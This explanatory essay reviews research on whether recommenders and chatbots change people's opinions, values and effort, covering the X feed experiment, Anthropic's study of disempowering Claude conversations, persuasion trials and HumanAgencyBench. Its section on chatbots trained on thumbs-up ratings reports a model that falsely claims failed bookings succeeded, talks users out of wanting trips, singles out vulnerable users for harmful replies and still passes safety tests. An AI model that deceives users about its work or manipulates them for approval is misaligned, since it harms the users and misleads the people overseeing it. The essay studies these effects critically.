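A longer experiment did change people's opinions. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X in 2023 to either a chronological feed or one chosen by the platform's algorithm. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia. After about seven weeks, people who had moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used the platform more. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider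 important, according to a passage quoted from the paper, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

Switching the algorithm off had little effect. According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, this was because users had begun to follow conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept following them afterwards. This may also explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

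The study shows that a recommender in everyday use can change what people think about current issues, and that switching it off does not simply undo the change. This is weaker than Russell's claim. The algorithm had no effect on which party people said they supported, so deeper loyalties may not have moved. In the formal model's terms, part of what lasted was a change in the state of the world, namely a list of accounts, and not necessarily in the person. The study also did not test whether people with the new opinions were easier to please, or whether X's training favoured the change for that reason. People may have used the platform more because the algorithm chose livelier posts.

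Recommenders can probably change people, as Carroll and colleagues concluded in their 2023 paper on manipulation, citing studies of moods, beliefs and preferences. There is still no good evidence that any deployed recommender changes people because doing so makes them easier to satisfy. A company could investigate this better than outsiders can. It could check whether a change in its users' tastes raises their later clicks, and whether its system still promotes the same material when training ignores those clicks.

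### Chatbots trained on a thumbs-up

Researchers can test this more directly with chatbots, by training one on users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more replies like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the new version.

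The experiments used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different starting points. In one, users discussed personal problems as if with a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or use violence. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the chatbot after acting on its advice. In the other two, users asked political questions or wanted to book a trip. The chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training, and its behaviour grew more extreme. It encouraged drug use, agreed with the most extreme political views and left out the risks of harmful choices.

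The booking conversations come closest to engineered contentment. The booking tool always failed, and users gave the chatbot poor ratings if it admitted this. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to make the user want the trip less, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Nobody had told it to do this, but it got better ratings by weakening a desire it could not satisfy.

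Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers also ran tests in which only some users rewarded the harmful replies. They gave these users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described the rest as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that looked only at average conversations could easily miss this. An assistant might likewise encourage Ana to build furniture but soothe the carpenter who lost his trade, if he is lonely enough to reward it for soothing him.

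The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing safety examples into the training. This barely reduced the behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give a company false confidence. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

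These results are strong evidence that training will exploit a weakness in users' ratings if there is one, but much weaker evidence about how often real users' ratings have such a weakness, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that the ratings do not represent most people, and say that the conversations about whether to try something harmful used an unrealistic set-up. They think a minority of real users might respond in similar ways. Researchers can study real conversations to see how people rate those that leave them less in charge of their lives.

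The conversations also had only one or two replies from the chatbot. It could flatter or deceive a user, or discourage them from taking a trip, but it had no time to give anyone a lasting new desire and then collect better ratings for months. To test whether an assistant would treat Ana as the theorem predicts, researchers would have to train it on much longer relationships, with users whose wishes could change. They could then vary how far into the future ratings count in training, and see whether the assistant stops helping with the furniture once that period is long enough for changing her to bring higher total ratings.

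## What chatbots have been shown to do to people's values

The chatbots in those training experiments learned to exploit users whom the researchers had invented. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million private conversations that real people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, over about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and a third, Duvenaud, is a former employee. Only Anthropic holds the conversations, so outsiders could not have done the study and can't easily check it.

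### Beliefs, judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about the world are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might press her into ranking jobs above wildlife, although she cares more about the wildlife. Or it might write a public comment for her that misstates her position, and she might be too busy to correct it.

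Under this definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is not disempowered, even if he can do very little. Losing a skill is not disempowerment in itself either. People who rely on satellite navigation have forgotten how to steer by the stars, but they still get where they want to go.

It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what people truly value, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. Doctors have a similar potential to mislead patients, because patients depend on them for both diagnosis and treatment, but most doctors do not abuse it.

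In the severe cases involving beliefs, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" to people who thought they were prophets or that relatives and intelligence services were stalking them. It mostly agreed with what people already believed and seldom invented facts. In conversations about values, people asked who was right in a quarrel, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking the users what they wanted from a relationship. In conversations about actions, it wrote complete romantic messages for people to send and added instructions, such as waiting three or four hours before sending them. People usually asked for this help, and few argued with what they got.

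The people who relied most heavily on Claude came closest to leading passive lives. Some consulted it before almost everything they did, including, in one case, whether to shower or eat first. But many of them were already in trouble. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance, the person had no working support from anyone else. For these people, asking a chatbot about such small decisions may be a symptom of a breakdown that had other causes.

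### Claude as the judge of Claude

To protect people's privacy, the researchers used AI to read and rate the conversations. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It then grouped similar cases and summarised them.

The researchers checked the ratings against human ones on a test set, and over 95 per cent were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it except where the human rating was "severe". The screening step also lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The program was supposed to find people who treated Claude as their master, but it also mistakenly flagged people who made Claude call them master.

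About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Fewer had severe potential to distort value judgements or actions, though each kind appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate potential was much more common, especially in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

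The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some reported confronting supposed conspirators or ending relationships. In another 0.018 per cent, people had acted against their own values. Several had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, and a typical complaint was "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements.

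They regard these figures as lower bounds, because few people return to a chatbot to report what its advice led to. That is reasonable for regretted messages. The figure for false beliefs could also be too high, since many people already had their suspicions before talking to Claude, and a transcript cannot show what they would have believed without it.

The study would almost certainly have missed Greta, the cook who lost interest in opening a restaurant. On any one evening, her assistant told her nothing false and left the decision to her, so a rater would have found little wrong. The researchers assessed each conversation separately and could not follow anyone over time. Their definition also compares a person's actions with her own values, and once Greta no longer values having a restaurant, giving it up is consistent with her values. A chatbot could therefore make many people content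 with less without raising the rates above.

### More cases in 2025, and more thumbs-up

Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10 per cent.

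The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it continued for several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have appeared at once. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as the models improved, people may have had fewer technical failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of the ratings. Personal topics did become more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics cannot fully explain the rise.

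Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, whether it concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The pattern held across topics, so topic alone does not explain it. Training could exploit this sort of weakness in real people's ratings. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a reply that asked them to make up their own mind.

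Ratings were also above average where people seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average where people had acted against their own values, probably because those people often expressed regret in the conversation. A man whose message to his girlfriend ended the relationship knows that something went wrong. If he had instead come to believe that his neighbours were spying on him, he would think he had learned something. Companies that rely on users' ratings are therefore least likely to notice a chatbot's influence when it has worked.

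Developers do not usually train a chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They often use a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people would prefer, and reward the chatbot for replies that the model scores highly. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over from the user. They generated 32 replies to each and let the model choose. The replies it chose were about as disempowering as the replies overall, so it did little to encourage or correct the problem. That is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but the prompts were artificial, and the program that graded the replies sometimes graded nearly identical ones differently.

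### Five minutes about a rude husband

Unlike transcripts, an experiment can show what a conversation caused. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to judge eight events, such as a man loudly telling his wife that her dinner tastes awful. Participants rated each event from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated it again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight once more.

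For half the events, the researchers told the chatbot to change the person's mind without revealing that it was trying to. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. For the other events, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

| Chatbot's aim | People | First rating | Just after | Two weeks later |
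|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the person stricter | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Make the person more lenient | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed people's moral values and that the effect lasted and even grew. The growth is doubtful because, in their own data, ratings just after the chat and two weeks later did not differ significantly. It is harder to tell whether the effect lasted at all, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way on their own.

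Suppose a student who has just quarrelled with her father rates the rude husband at 8, although on most days she would say 6. When she rates him again two weeks later, her rating will probably be closer to 6, even if she has talked to nobody. A student who was unusually cheerful at first and gave him a 3 would probably rate him higher the second time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In this experiment, both students would look as if the chatbot had persuaded them.

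The row for neutral chats does not rule out a drift toward the middle of the scale, because it averages high and low ratings together. If one student goes from 8 to 7 and another from 2 to 3, their average stays at 5. The researchers therefore split the neutral events into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Just after the chat, neither set had changed significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had argued about had moved in both directions, which is decent evidence of an immediate effect.

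Their check on the two-week result is much weaker. Ratings of the neutral events that people had first rated above 5 fell significantly between the end of the chat and the follow-up, which the researchers call regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. The researchers take this difference as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it could also mean that the neutral ratings had fallen to the same level. In a hypothetical case, both sets start at 7.5. The chatbot immediately lowers its set to 7.0, where it stays, and the neutral set drifts down to 7.0 over the next two weeks. The chatbot would then have had no lasting effect, yet the results would pass the researchers' test.

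The paper does not report the key test, which would compare the first rating with the one two weeks later, for persuaded events and for neutral events that started equally high or low. The low ratings rose by about a point and a half. Regression to the mean alone may not explain that rise, but the ratings came from only 26 people, and the researchers' check for that direction was inconclusive.

Even the immediate effect could have come from reflection rather than persuasion. In the persuasion trials, people discussed the event for five minutes, but in the neutral trials they talked about pets. Anyone who thinks about a rude husband for five minutes, alone or with a friend, may find excuses for him that they had overlooked. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed a chatbot that discussed the event without taking a side.

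The researchers also say that people were unaware of the influence, because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone who is obviously trying to persuade them. Judging one husband differently is also not the same as changing one's values. The chatbot had no lasting overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, which fits a change of verdict better than a change of values.

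### Values that moved and came back

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured something closer to values in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They had 200 Americans write advice on three dilemmas taken from real online posts. In one, a man could take a better-paid job in another city or stay where his partner preferred to live. After each dilemma, the participants rated how much they resembled people with various goals, and the researchers worked out how much weight each person gave to personal aims compared with duties and concern for others.

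Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think and never to recommend anything, without mentioning any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written text about the same considerations. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

After the conversation, people gave more weight to personal aims. Compared with those who had read the text, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a 1-to-6 scale, in much the same direction with all three chatbots. The differences were close to zero after the third dilemma, which took about six minutes. How much people liked their chatbot did not predict how far they shifted.

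The conversations also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, so the extra thinking may account for some of the shift. But this test was better controlled than the one in Hong Kong, because the researchers compared people with others who had considered the same dilemma. It also used different questions each time, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. In Hong Kong, people rated the same eight events three times, and some may have remembered their revised ratings and stuck to them.

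The two results are compatible. A chatbot may be able to change someone's opinion of a particular act for weeks, especially if it tries to, while their broader priorities return to normal by the next task. If so, a single conversation is unlikely to make people want different lives.

A brief shift can still matter if a person makes a decision while it lasts. The man with the job offer might accept it during those ten minutes and spend years in the other city. Greta talks to her assistant every evening, so a shift that fades by morning could return each night. Rahman and colleagues do not know whether such shifts build up with repeated use or weaken as people get used to the chatbot. The shift they found was also the opposite of resignation to an idle life, because most of it came from people caring more about personal success.

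### Better than the professionals

The evidence is stronger for chatbots that are trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI changed people's attitudes more than lay people or elite competitive debaters did. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI still outperformed them by 5.9 percentage points.

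The AI also got people to donate more to a charity. It raised donations by between 16.6 and 26 percentage points compared with a control group, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6. People thought the AI gave them more information about what their money would achieve, and also rated it higher on measures such as stirring their emotions and making them expect to regret refusing.

Everyone had to type, which probably gave the AI an advantage, since a canvasser who is persuasive on a doorstep may be much less so in text. But people already talk to chatbots in text, so the advantage is realistic.

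Persuading someone to give to charity is also not the same as changing their values. Most donors presumably cared about sick children or clean water before the conversation, and the AI connected that concern to a payment. Persuading the carpenter that his trade was never worth caring about would be a different task. But an AI would not need to change his values to make him more passive. It could use the same methods to persuade him each month to put off looking for a workshop.

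### Wanting the chatbot more and liking it less

Emotional reliance could keep someone in such conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in which people talked repeatedly to AI systems that sought a relationship with them to varying degrees. They tracked how much people liked the AI and how much they wanted it, judging wanting partly by how distressed people felt at parting from it. For 23 per cent of participants, wanting went up while liking went down, a pattern familiar from addiction.

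That figure is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by whether liking and wanting had each risen or fallen. If both had drifted at random, about a quarter of the participants would have been in each group.

The comparison between groups that the researchers treated differently is more convincing. They estimated that for every 23 people who had emotional rather than political conversations, one more person showed the addictive pattern. When people had emotional conversations with an AI that sought a relationship, as in a companion app, it was one more in every 11. Sharma and colleagues report that the trial found no lasting benefit to people's psychological health to offset this.

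Most people do not become dependent on chatbots within a few weeks. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), participants on average disagreed that they had any of five symptoms of dependence. By the end, 22 people (14.8 per cent) reported at least one symptom, which is a low threshold for dependence.

Outside any experiment, many users became attached to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a warm and often flattering manner. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Users protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

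The protests show that some people cared a great deal about one chatbot, but not that it had changed what they valued. People also protest when a brewery closes their pub, and they may be right about what they are losing. The protests do show that a company that wants to make its chatbot less soothing may have to go against the wishes of its most loyal customers. In this case, those customers got what they asked for, at least for a while.

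### What happens to effort

There appears to be no published study of whether people become less ambitious, try less hard or accept more passive lives after using a chatbot for a long time. Such a study would provide the most direct evidence about engineered contentment.

The nearest thing to evidence that chatbots change people's values is a set of short experiments on persistence. In one from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension questions, about half of them with AI help. Everyone answered the last three questions alone, and the people who had been helped got 76 per cent right, compared with 89 per cent for the others. The people who had been helped also skipped more questions. Earlier experiments with mathematical problems gave similar results.

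The effect appeared within one session and may only reflect the disruption of losing a tool partway through a task. Someone whose calculator breaks halfway through an exam will also do worse on the remaining sums and may skip some, without having become less persistent. It is also plausible that people who get used to easy answers lose patience with hard ones. To show that, we would need to know whether the same people gave up sooner the following week, and on something they cared about.

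Trials of companion chatbots have been only slightly longer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) ran for three weeks, and earlier trials of this kind ran for three to five, whereas Greta's change took eighteen months. Comparing heavy users with other people would not show whether chatbots lead people to give up on their plans, because those who have already given up may have more time to talk to a chatbot. A company could ask new users what they hoped to do in the next two years, give a random half of them an assistant that sometimes asked how those plans were going, and see what each group had done.

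### Testing assistants and writing rules for them

Testing how chatbots behave is easier than testing what they do to people over several years. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape her future by acting on her surroundings. It covers six behaviours, with 500 simulated requests for each. One AI model wrote the requests and another marked the replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. The table gives the average scores of 25 assistants.

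| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd preference that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
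| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out essential information | 24.2% |

Scores varied widely between developers. Anthropic's assistants did best overall. They scored 59.5 per cent for leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8 per cent for those of Elon Musk's xAI. But Anthropic's did worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1 per cent, while Meta's scored 56.2 per cent.

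"Value manipulation" has an unusual meaning here. Sturgeon and colleagues gave the simulated users strange values, such as a fondness for palindromes, so that moral and political disputes would not affect the scores. An assistant lost points if it steered users towards money instead. Even a friend's questions about a plan to turn down a good salary because the figure was not a palindrome would lose points. A low score therefore shows that an assistant tends to push people towards conventional goals, not that it deceives them or exploits their weaknesses.

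Newer assistants did not always score higher. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 per cent for maintaining social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7. Some people would call that an improvement, since they see nothing wrong with an AI companion. The newest systems in the test, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, now have successors that may behave differently. Each test consisted of a single request and reply, so an assistant could score perfectly and still talk someone out of her plans over a year of conversations.

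OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their assistants should behave. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should not flatter users or steer them in pursuit of its own agenda. It should also support their ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids persuasion that exploits people's psychological weaknesses. Claude should also not encourage reliance on itself that is not in a person's interest, though reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

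These rules are sensible, and a chatbot that followed them would not have told anyone he was a prophet. They may do less for Greta, whose assistant had no agenda of its own. A programmer who would rather have working code than a lesson can endorse relying on Claude for it, and the code won't change his mind. Greta would probably endorse relying on her assistant too, but her evenings with it helped shape that opinion.
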